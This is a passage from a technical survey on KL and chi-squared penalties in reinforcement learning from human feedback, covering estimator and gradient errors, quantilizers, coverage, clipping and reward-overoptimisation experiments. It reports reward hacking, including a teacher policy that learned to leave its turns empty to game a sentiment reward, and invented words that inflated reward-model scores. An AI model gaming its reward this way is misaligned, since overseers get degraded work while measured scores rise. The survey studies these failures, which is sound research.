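Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a human demonstrator never takes some action, but the imitator hasn't seen enough data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. If the imitator otherwise matches the demonstrator, KL(demonstrator || imitator) is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the demonstrator. A policy allowed 1 nat of KL from the imitator could take the action 36% of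 the time.

Their main theorem shows that this uncertainty is unavoidable in new situations. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the demonstrator will pursue high reward. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two. The twin's program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. If that takes 100 extra bits, the imitator must give the twin at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight. A policy that makes the same switch then adds at most 100 bits, or 69 nats, to its total KL divergence from the imitator, however long it acts after the event.

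More training data barely helps. As the data grows, some simple events that were once unprecedented occur, but the complexity of the simplest event that is still unprecedented grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem is alarming only if policies with nearly maximal reward are dangerous, a claim the paper takes from earlier arguments.

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so the team ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. The trained policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was the positive sentiment of each student reply, from 0 to 1. The team built the policy so that its total KL from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, rather than using a penalty.

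With a total KL of 20 nats, the teacher learned to leave its turns empty. The student then did the same, and each empty student reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Short turns also left room for more replies, and so for more reward. The KL came mostly from the start of the conversation, since Mixtral readily continues a pattern of empty turns once the transcript contains one. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%. In longer conversations, empty turns were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL rather than the KL per token.

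The experiment clearly shows that a modest KL budget allows a lasting change of behaviour. It is weaker evidence that imitation is the cause, because that requires silent teachers to be rarer among people than in Mixtral's predictions. The paper supports this only with a plausibility argument. 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the team doubts that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a silent teacher. A crude sentiment reward would probably have produced some bad policy with any reference policy.

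Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models give action A probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0, and give action B the rest. Averaging them would give A about 0.08. The pessimistic imitator gives A zero and B 0.8, and asks a human for help with probability 0.2. If the set includes the true demonstrator, no action gets more probability than the demonstrator gives it. Any policy within K nats of the pessimistic imitator is then within K nats of the demonstrator.

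The imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which also proves that the imitator's total KL from the demonstrator over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step shrinks. Its requests for help also become rarer over time. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues mention an ensemble of models as a possible approximation, but are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because it might leave out the hypothesis that matters.

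### Chi-squared penalties

KL is lenient towards rare answers because it charges for the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref. The chi-squared divergence charges for the ratio itself:

χ²(π || π_ref) = E[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] − 1, averaged over the policy's answers

The χ² divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy limits the average reward error. If an error has mean zero and standard deviation σ on the reference policy's answers, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its mean on the trained policy's answers is at most σ√χ². This holds even if the error has heavy tails, as long as its variance is finite.

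Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about true reward. They assume that the measured reward has a correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Let g be the policy's gain in measured reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least:

(1/r) × ( g − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

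With r = 0.8 and g = 1, a policy with a χ² of 2 must improve true reward by at least 0.19. At a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, so it no longer rules out a drop in true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, answer that one should plan for the worst true reward compatible with the correlation. They solve for that worst case exactly and get a tighter bound:

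r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

In the example this gives 0.20 instead of 0.19, and at a χ² of 1 it gives 0.8 instead of 0.5. Both bounds turn negative when χ² exceeds g²/(1 − r²), so the newer one doesn't certify any policy that the older one could not. Training against the newer bound still selects different policies, and these had better worst-case returns in all five of the paper's test environments.

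Both results depend on r, a correlation with the true reward that nobody can measure because nobody can observe the true reward. Both also require the policy to produce only outputs that the reference policy sometimes produces. For other outputs, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad.

Laidlaw and colleagues' second change, which may matter more, is to compare the situations that two policies reach in tasks with many steps, instead of the actions they choose in a given situation. In their simulated insulin pump, giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change in actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on actions left the true reward there at −73.4 thousand, no better than the reference policy's −72.6 thousand. Applying the KL penalty to situations improved the reward to −48.9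 thousand, and a chi-squared penalty on situations improved it to −47.6 thousand. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing situations instead of actions, and little came from replacing KL with chi-squared.

For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two comparisons are the same, so the only remaining choice is which divergence to use. When a large reward model was used in place of the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.37, training without a penalty scored 9.16, training with a KL penalty scored 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty scored 16.94. The difference between KL and chi-squared is smaller than the spread between KL runs, and the reported scores use the best coefficient for each method. These results support using a penalty far more strongly than they support choosing chi-squared over KL.

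*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO). Its method, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which corresponds to penalizing chi-squared and KL divergence together. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the optimum under the KL penalty alone can multiply an answer's probability by up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. The mixed penalty limits this factor to roughly 1 + 1/β, or 21.

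In an example from the paper, a safe answer has a reference probability of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers each have a reference probability of 1/2,000, and one is excellent (reward 1) while the other is worthless (reward 0). If the preference data happen to contain neither rare answer, the reward model may score the worthless one above the excellent one. At β = 0.05, DPO then gives the worthless answer 96% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.5% of the time and the safe answer nearly always.

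The calculation is the same if the reward model scores the rare answers correctly, but then DPO would find the excellent answer and χPO would almost never give it. Which method is better depends on whether the rewards for rare answers are accurate. They often aren't in the paper's setting, where the data is a fixed set of human preferences between answers sampled from the reference policy. They are more reliable when a sound verifier checks every new answer.

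In a summarisation test with a one-billion-parameter model at standard settings, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes through the data instead of one, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. With β cut to 0.005, DPO fell to 14.7% after one pass and χPO only to 50.6%. The same β restrains χPO more than DPO, so the two were not equally restrained, but the result does show that a bad setting harms χPO much less. The formal guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

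Another option is to build the caution into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar answers, and reports that PPO then needs no KL penalty. With the ordinary reward model, removing the penalty made the policy much worse.

### Quantilizers

A stricter approach caps the ratio π/π_ref for every answer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced one such design, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. Taylor was concerned about agents that maximise an incomplete goal, such as making money on the stock market with no regard for whether they cause a crash. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by measured reward and picks at random from the top fraction, say the top 1%, as weighted by a trusted base distribution. For a language model, this could mean sampling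 10,000 answers from the reference policy, keeping the 100 that score best and returning one of them at random.

A 1% quantilizer makes no answer more than 100 times as probable as it is under the reference policy. Its expected harm is therefore at most 100 times the reference policy's, even for harms that nobody has thought of or can measure. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, and its χ² divergence is 99. The table shows how much a policy could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer if it matched the quantilizer on only one of these measures.

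| Limit on the policy | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million answer |
|---|---|
| KL of 4.6 nats | 38% |
| χ² of 99 | 1% |
| Ratio of 100 for every answer | 0.01% |

The guarantee is useful only if 100 times the base distribution's expected harm is acceptable. The guarantee also has to cover the whole course of action. An agent that quantilizes three successive decisions separately could multiply a risk by 100³, or one million, and a model that did so at every token would soon have no useful limit on its risk.

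### Coverage

Every limit of this kind applies to good answers as much as bad ones. If the only correct proof has a reference probability of one in a million, a 1% quantilizer produces it, on average, at most once in 10,000 attempts. The probability that the reference policy gives to good answers is called its coverage.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage with a coefficient equal to the largest ratio π*/π_ref over all answers, where π* is the optimal policy for a given β. A high coefficient means poor coverage. They distinguish how many answers the verifier or the human has to score during learning from how many the model has to generate.

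An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative answers can learn from few scores, even when the reference policy has poor coverage and almost never succeeds. In the hardest cases, however, any algorithm must either have a large share of all possible answers scored or generate a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient. The proof uses a problem in which only one of many responses is good. The learner can search blindly through the possible settings of the model, which takes exponentially long, or keep sampling from the reference policy until the good response appears. A large β removes the difficulty only because the optimum then barely raises the probability of that response.

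Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, nearly reaches the limit. It draws many answers from the reference policy but obtains a score only when an answer differs enough from those already scored. It then samples from a reweighted reference policy, ignoring its reward estimate where it has too little data. It needs few scores, and the number of samples it draws grows with the coverage coefficient. These results assume that training changes only a linear function of fixed features, as if it adjusted only a network's last layer. Foster and colleagues present this linear case as a starting point for the general one.

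*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage, and that coverage generalises faster than the prediction loss. A model's pre-training loss can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will respond to reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

Poor coverage of whole answers matters less if the learner can explore step by step. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the reference policy gets each one right with probability 0.1. It writes the whole proof once in 10 billion attempts, but a learner that can return to a correct partial proof and retry the next step needs only about ten attempts per step. Foster and colleagues prove this kind of improvement under the further assumption that the optimal policy can itself generate text token by token in their restricted model. Their method also has to identify which partial answers are worth continuing.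 Clay and colleagues supplied that information by hand when they gave partial credit for intermediate steps.

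## Calculation and tests: how the penalty is computed

The theory treats KL(π || π_ref) as a known number, but training software can only estimate it. The formula used for the estimate and where the program applies it determine which penalty the model trains against. Some common combinations apply a different penalty from the intended one, and one applies no penalty.

### Three estimators

Like the expected reward, the exact KL divergence over whole responses is a sum with too many terms to compute. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are more than 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible responses of 1,000 tokens. Software instead samples responses from the policy, runs the reference policy on the same text, and compares the two probabilities of each sampled token. If ℓ is the log ratio log(π/π_ref) for that token, the three common estimators are:

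k1 = ℓ

k2 = ½ ℓ²

k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + ℓ

Adding up the values for all tokens gives an estimate for the response. k1 follows directly from the definition of KL divergence. The researcher John Schulman introduced k2 and k3 in a blog post.

Suppose the next token can only be A or B. As in the first KL example, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1.

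| Sampled token | Probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| B | 0.1 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |

The true divergence is 0.368. Here k1 and k3 are unbiased, meaning that their averages over many samples equal the true value, while k2 is biased. Variance measures how widely single estimates scatter around their average. The k3 estimator adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples and usually cancels some of the noise, and it cancels much more when the two models are close. If the policy's probability for A were only 0.6, the true divergence would be 0.020, and the standard deviation would be 0.199 for k1 but 0.005 for k3. In the table's example, the models are further apart and k3 is slightly noisier than k1.

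*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) compared the estimators on a problem with 100 possible answers. The k3 estimator was more accurate than k1. The k2 estimator was also more accurate than k1 with few samples but less accurate with many, because averaging more samples reduces noise but not k2's bias.

### Why the right average can give the wrong gradient

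A program can put the penalty in the reward or in the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. To put it in the reward, the program treats the estimate as a fixed number, multiplies it by β and subtracts the result from the score. To put it in the loss, the program adds β times the estimate and differentiates the estimate with respect to the model's weights. PPO for language models usually puts k1 in the reward, while GRPO popularised putting k3 in the loss.

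The case for k3 rests on its low variance and correct average, but training uses only the gradient. Changing the weights affects the average penalty in two ways: it changes the estimate for each response, and it changes how often the policy writes that response. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ log π]

A penalty in the loss gives only the first term of the gradient, because automatic differentiation doesn't pass through the sampling, while a penalty in the reward gives only the second. For k1, the first term is zero, since the reference probability doesn't depend on the weights and ∇ log π averages to zero. So k1 gives the correct gradient in the reward, but in the loss it adds noise and, on average, no penalty.

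The next table gives the average slope of each version in the example with respect to the log odds of A. A positive slope pushes A's probability back down towards the reference value of 0.5.

| Version | Slope |
|---|---|
| Exact KL(π \|\| π_ref) | 0.198 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.198 |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 0.400 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 |
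| k3 in both | 0.198 |

k2 has the wrong average but the right gradient. k3 in the loss has the right average but the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref || π), which here pushes about twice as hard. For single-token answers, training with GRPO's version therefore leads to the optimum for the reversed penalty instead of π*.

k3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference. It's never negative, so it lowers the reward for both tokens, and it lowers B's more. Training then makes B rarer still, although the policy already writes it less often than the reference does.

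Computing the loss token by token introduces another error when responses have many tokens. Suppose a token has a log ratio of 0.1 but commits the policy to a continuation that adds 5 nats. The correct gradient penalizes that token for all 5.1 nats, whereas a token-by-token loss penalizes it for only 0.1. Tang and Munos point out that such a loss gives at best part of the gradient for the whole response. This also limits the advantage of using k2 in the loss, because its gradient is exactly right only if the program treats the response as one action or the response has one token.

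### Is k3 in the loss a mistake?

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls k3 in the loss a biased first-order approximation. The correct gradient multiplies ∇ log π by log(π/π_ref), while k3 in the loss multiplies it by 1 − π_ref/π. The two factors are nearly equal when the models are close, but if the policy gives an answer 100 times its reference probability, the correct factor is 4.6 and k3's is 0.99. If the policy gives it a hundredth of its reference probability, the correct factor is −4.6 and k3's is −99.

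The first of these errors matters more when the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference. With k3 in the loss, the factor never exceeds 1, even when training makes an output common that the reference policy almost never writes. The penalty therefore falls furthest short of its intended strength on the rare behaviours that developers most want it to hold back. The second error occasionally produces very large updates, when the policy samples an output it now almost never writes.

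Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, view k3 more favourably. They show that it is exactly the unnormalised KL, a version of the divergence that also works for quantities that don't add up to one, and treat it as one legitimate choice among several. Tang and Munos argue instead that implementations such as GRPO's are a bug, because the restraint comes from a term whose only purpose was to reduce noise. If a program multiplied that term by zero, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the penalty would disappear.

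Liu's and Zhang's teams find the same fault in GRPO's KL term when the samples come from an older version of the policy. The term leaves out the importance weight these samples need, which is the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older one's. Including the weight in the loss would correct for the older samples and also supply the missing second term of the gradient, because the weight depends on the current policy and is differentiated too. The second term appears even when the samples are fresh and the weight equals one. With the weight included, k1 and k3 are both correct at the level of single tokens.

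Zhang and colleagues report gains on competition mathematics of up to 6 percentage points over DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. Their method also changes the clipping and updates the reference policy during training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the corrected penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a simpler fix that uses k3 for the reported value and k2 for the gradient.

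### What happens in training

Shah and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set, with a verifier and four values of β from 0.05 to 1. They then tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

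| Version | Result with fresh samples |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable, best of the four |
| k3 in the loss | Stable, less accurate |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at two values of β for Qwen and three for Llama |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

When Qwen trained stably with k1 in the loss, it performed about as well as it did without a penalty, as the mathematics predicts. With four updates per batch, training collapsed at every β. Liu and colleagues, who set β to 0.5 and used fresh samples throughout, saw no collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Their training with k1 in the loss was nearly indistinguishable from training without a penalty.

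At β = 0.05, Qwen scored an average of 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science, in relative terms, with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%). Using k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, therefore helped both models, but these runs don't show that it helps more with unfamiliar subjects.

They also don't show that bias alone caused the difference. An equal β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, and Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as β rose, so a version with a stronger penalty would have scored worse for that reason too. Another experiment does support their explanation. Qwen did better with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes its gradient correct, than with k3 in the loss alone. Using k3 in both places scored highest on science, and k1 in the reward scored highest on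 mathematics.

Tang and Munos found much less difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards for the same KL divergence. They suggest that the two directions of KL hardly differ while the policy is close to the reference. The penalty may also have been too weak for its exact form to matter much, since a β of 0.001 is a fiftieth of the smallest that Shah and colleagues used in their runs with fresh samples. Tang and Munos also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, and these two models started far apart. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress. Gradients that counted each token's effect on later tokens did better still.

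Shah and colleagues then trained with delayed samples at an asynchrony level of 10, so responses could be about ten updates old. They set β to 0.005 and trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number. None of the four versions has a correct gradient for the whole response in this setting, but the results followed the same pattern. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with the other two versions or no penalty. In the final tests of Qwen2.5-7B, k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss.

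### A coefficient that adjusts itself

The average value of an estimator does matter when a program uses it to set β. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach their target KL divergence. Lambert gives the rule:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured divergence is 9 nats and β is 0.100. The relative error is 0.5, which the rule caps at 0.2, so β rises to 0.102. If the divergence were 6.6 nats instead, the error would be 0.1 and β would rise to 0.101. At 3 nats, β would fall to 0.098.

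With a limit of 0.2 and a gain of 0.1, β changes by at most 2% per update, so one noisy measurement can't disrupt training. But doubling β takes about 35 updates, and a policy that moves quickly can overshoot its target in that time. The main advantage of adjusting β is that runs with different random seeds end up at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare. Most later recipes use a small fixed β or no penalty.

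### Staying near the sampling policy

PPO's clipping also limits how far a policy moves, but it measures distance from the sampling policy μ, the version that generated the current batch. For each token, the program computes the ratio π/μ. Training raises the probability of tokens in responses that scored above average until the ratio passes 1 + ε, and lowers the probability of tokens in below-average responses until the ratio falls below 1 − ε. A typical ε is 0.2. Clipping never blocks updates that bring the ratio back towards 1. GRPO uses the same rule.

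Clipping compares the policy with the sampling policy, which also changes during training, so it doesn't anchor the policy to its starting point. If a token's probability rose by a factor of 1.2 with each new batch, it could go from one in a billion to about 8% in 100 batches without ever leaving the permitted range. A KL penalty would count the whole change, because it compares the policy with the fixed reference policy.

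Clipping is meant to keep the batch informative. Responses from the sampling policy show how to improve a policy close to it, but become misleading as the two diverge. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on this error for language models. The bound grows with the square of the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any token. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their next-token probabilities. The bound is too loose to give a useful guarantee for real runs. For responses of 1,000 tokens with rewards between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.001 allows an error of 2, twice the range of the reward.

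They also argue that PPO's ratio measures this distance badly. The average of |π/μ − 1| over tokens sampled from μ is twice the total variation, so clipping in effect judges the whole distribution by one sample. Their example compares two changes:

| Change in the sampled token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Blocks further increases |
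| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Allows further decreases |

PPO blocks the small change and allows the large one. Qi and colleagues' method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), keeps PPO's rule about direction but blocks an update only when an estimate of the divergence exceeds a threshold. The simplest estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability, shown in the third column of the table. With a threshold of 0.1, DPPO would allow the small change and block the large one.

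Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already solve, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy in training. DPPO nearly reached 100%, while methods with no limit on the distance from the sampling policy eventually collapsed. The collapse was caused by at most 0.5% of updates, which sharply reduced the probability of tokens that were likely under the sampling policy, in responses that scored below average. Blocking only the updates that had lowered such a token's probability by more than 0.5 prevented the collapse, but a threshold of 0.8 did not.

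DPPO was also more stable and learned faster than GRPO in larger runs, including some with a 30-billion-parameter model. Later papers dispute the details. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises using one threshold for every position in a response, and *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) questions whether the sampled token's ratio correctly shows if an update increases the divergence.

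### Delayed samples and mismatched software

By 2026, distance from the sampling policy had become the more pressing problem, partly because of the delay between sampling and training. Agents that use tools can take many turns to finish a task, and a trainer that waits for them wastes time. Many developers therefore let the sampler keep generating samples while the trainer updates the weights. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used samples that were 2 or 8 versions old for mathematics and 64 versions old for tool use.

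The other cause is numerical. One program generates responses token by token, and another evaluates them in large batches to compute gradients. As Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. These differences build up over long tasks. If every token's log probability were off by 0.001 in the same direction, the probability of a 10,000-token response would be off by a factor of about 22,000. Lambert reports that TMax, a recipe for training agents to work in a computer terminal, showed no instability below five assistant turns and increasing instability past ten.

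A KL penalty doesn't measure either problem. At the first training step, the KL divergence is zero even if the two programs already disagree. The penalty can still help indirectly by making the policy change more slowly, which may be why it stabilised Shah and colleagues' delayed runs.

The comparison must also use the probabilities that the sampler recorded. Many open-source programs instead recompute them with the training software, which hides the mismatch. When Qi and colleagues switched DPPO to recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else, a stable run collapsed. Using the recorded probabilities also avoids recomputing them, which they estimate accounts for about 25% of training.

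Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the instability mainly to a consistent bias between the two programs that accumulates with every training step, and adds a correction that cancels it. He considers removing the mismatch entirely impractical because it would slow generation too much, but later results suggest otherwise. Shen, Hu and colleagues made the two programs agree exactly on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reduced generation speed by 8.7%. With matched programs, REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates on delayed samples, using importance weights without clipping them or rejecting any samples. Qi and colleagues' unrestricted runs, which used importance weights with mismatched programs, collapsed. The need for clipping and masks may therefore come more from the mismatch than from the delay.

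## Experiments with a known true objective: when reward rises and quality falls

Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the measured reward still rises but the quality it is meant to measure falls. It is hard to observe in ordinary training because developers use a reward model when true quality is impractical to measure at every step. To study it, researchers choose one measure to treat as true quality, train a policy on an imperfect approximation of it, and score the policy by both as it moves away from the reference policy.

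Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) treated human labellers' preferences as the true objective in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model but different KL penalty strengths. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with those written by the people who posted. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As weaker penalties allowed more optimisation, the labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with their choices.

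The most extreme policy was 250 nats from the reference, or about 5 nats per token for summaries of up to 48 tokens. For a post complaining about a replacement at work who watched Netflix all day, its summary began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer". The policy's summaries kept the rough gist of each post, but the invented words "postponees" and "thoghtwise" and the plea "pls halp" recurred in summaries of unrelated posts.

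### A large reward model in place of people

Human labellers are too expensive for the thousands of measurements that a precise curve needs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against a proxy with PPO or best-of-n sampling. They could then compute the gold score of any answer at any point. They scaled the scores so that the starting policy's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

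The gold model imitates human judgments imperfectly, so the experiment measures only the gap between two networks' scores. Gao and colleagues warn that different reward models' scores are substantially correlated, so the gold model may share some of the proxy's mistakes, which would then go undetected. The design also leaves out cases where labellers choose an answer that merely looks good. The policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the measured trends may not hold for stronger ones.

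### The fitted curves

The gold score first rose and then fell, and simple formulas fit it well in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first and b how soon it turns down. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the formula for reinforcement learning gives:

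| KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

Whatever the constants, this curve falls back to the starting policy's quality at about 7.4 times the KL at which it peaks. The best-of-n curve does so at 4 times the KL at its own peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They found the formula for reinforcement learning by trying several. It can't be right very close to the starting policy, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

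Larger proxies made overoptimisation milder. In reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same for all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 nats to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Policy size mattered less, though the team tried only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

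Gao and colleagues think the fall in true quality comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because true quality would then keep rising, as in the earlier light-tailed example. Gao and colleagues' explanation doesn't require heavy-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of such errors in two other reward models.

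The curves also show that KL is a poor way to compare different methods. The gold score peaked and then declined at much higher KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human judges. At equal average reward, PPO and best-of-n produced summaries of similar quality, but the PPO policy was further from the reference.

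### A KL penalty that works like early stopping

Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty coefficient β. At a given KL, the penalised runs reached a higher proxy score but no better gold score. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, where its gold score was about the same as that of an unpenalised run stopped at the same distance.

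The formula for the optimal policy π* is consistent with this result. This policy has the highest measured reward of any policy at its distance from the reference, but the formula does not include true quality, so the extra measured reward can consist entirely of error.

The finding comes from one experimental setup, and Gao and colleagues report signs that it is sensitive to the training settings. Even when β was zero, PPO's clipping slowed the policy's movement, so none of their runs was entirely unrestrained.

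Early stopping can still be valuable. In the chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the run without a penalty ended far below the reference policy and the run with a KL penalty ended slightly above it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the policies at the end of training, while Gao and colleagues compared them at equal distances. Both results make sense if a penalty keeps training from going past the peak but doesn't make the peak higher. The right β depends on where the peak is, and a developer can locate the peak only by measuring true quality some other way.

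Collecting new preferences during training might raise the peak itself. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each stage gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is:

d (a − b log d + b log k)

In the example, four stages would raise the score at 25 nats from 0.98 to 4.4. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it. It must fail when the number of stages, k, is large, because the original curve is wrong at very short distances.

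### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training once on 8,000 did.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule. They model the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference can then gain at most σ√(2K) in average quality. This follows from an inequality that holds for every positive t:

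gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This matches the start of the earlier curves, which rise there with the square root of KL.

The data set another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the rest. The best of 2M normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average, so no policy can gain more than that by using the data. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, the two limits together are:

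gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Moving further from the reference therefore stops helping once K reaches about log(1 + 2pM). If p is 0.1, this limit is 4.8 nats for 600 comparisons and 11 nats for 300,000. Having 500 times as much data raises the largest possible gain by only about 50%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows p for a real model.

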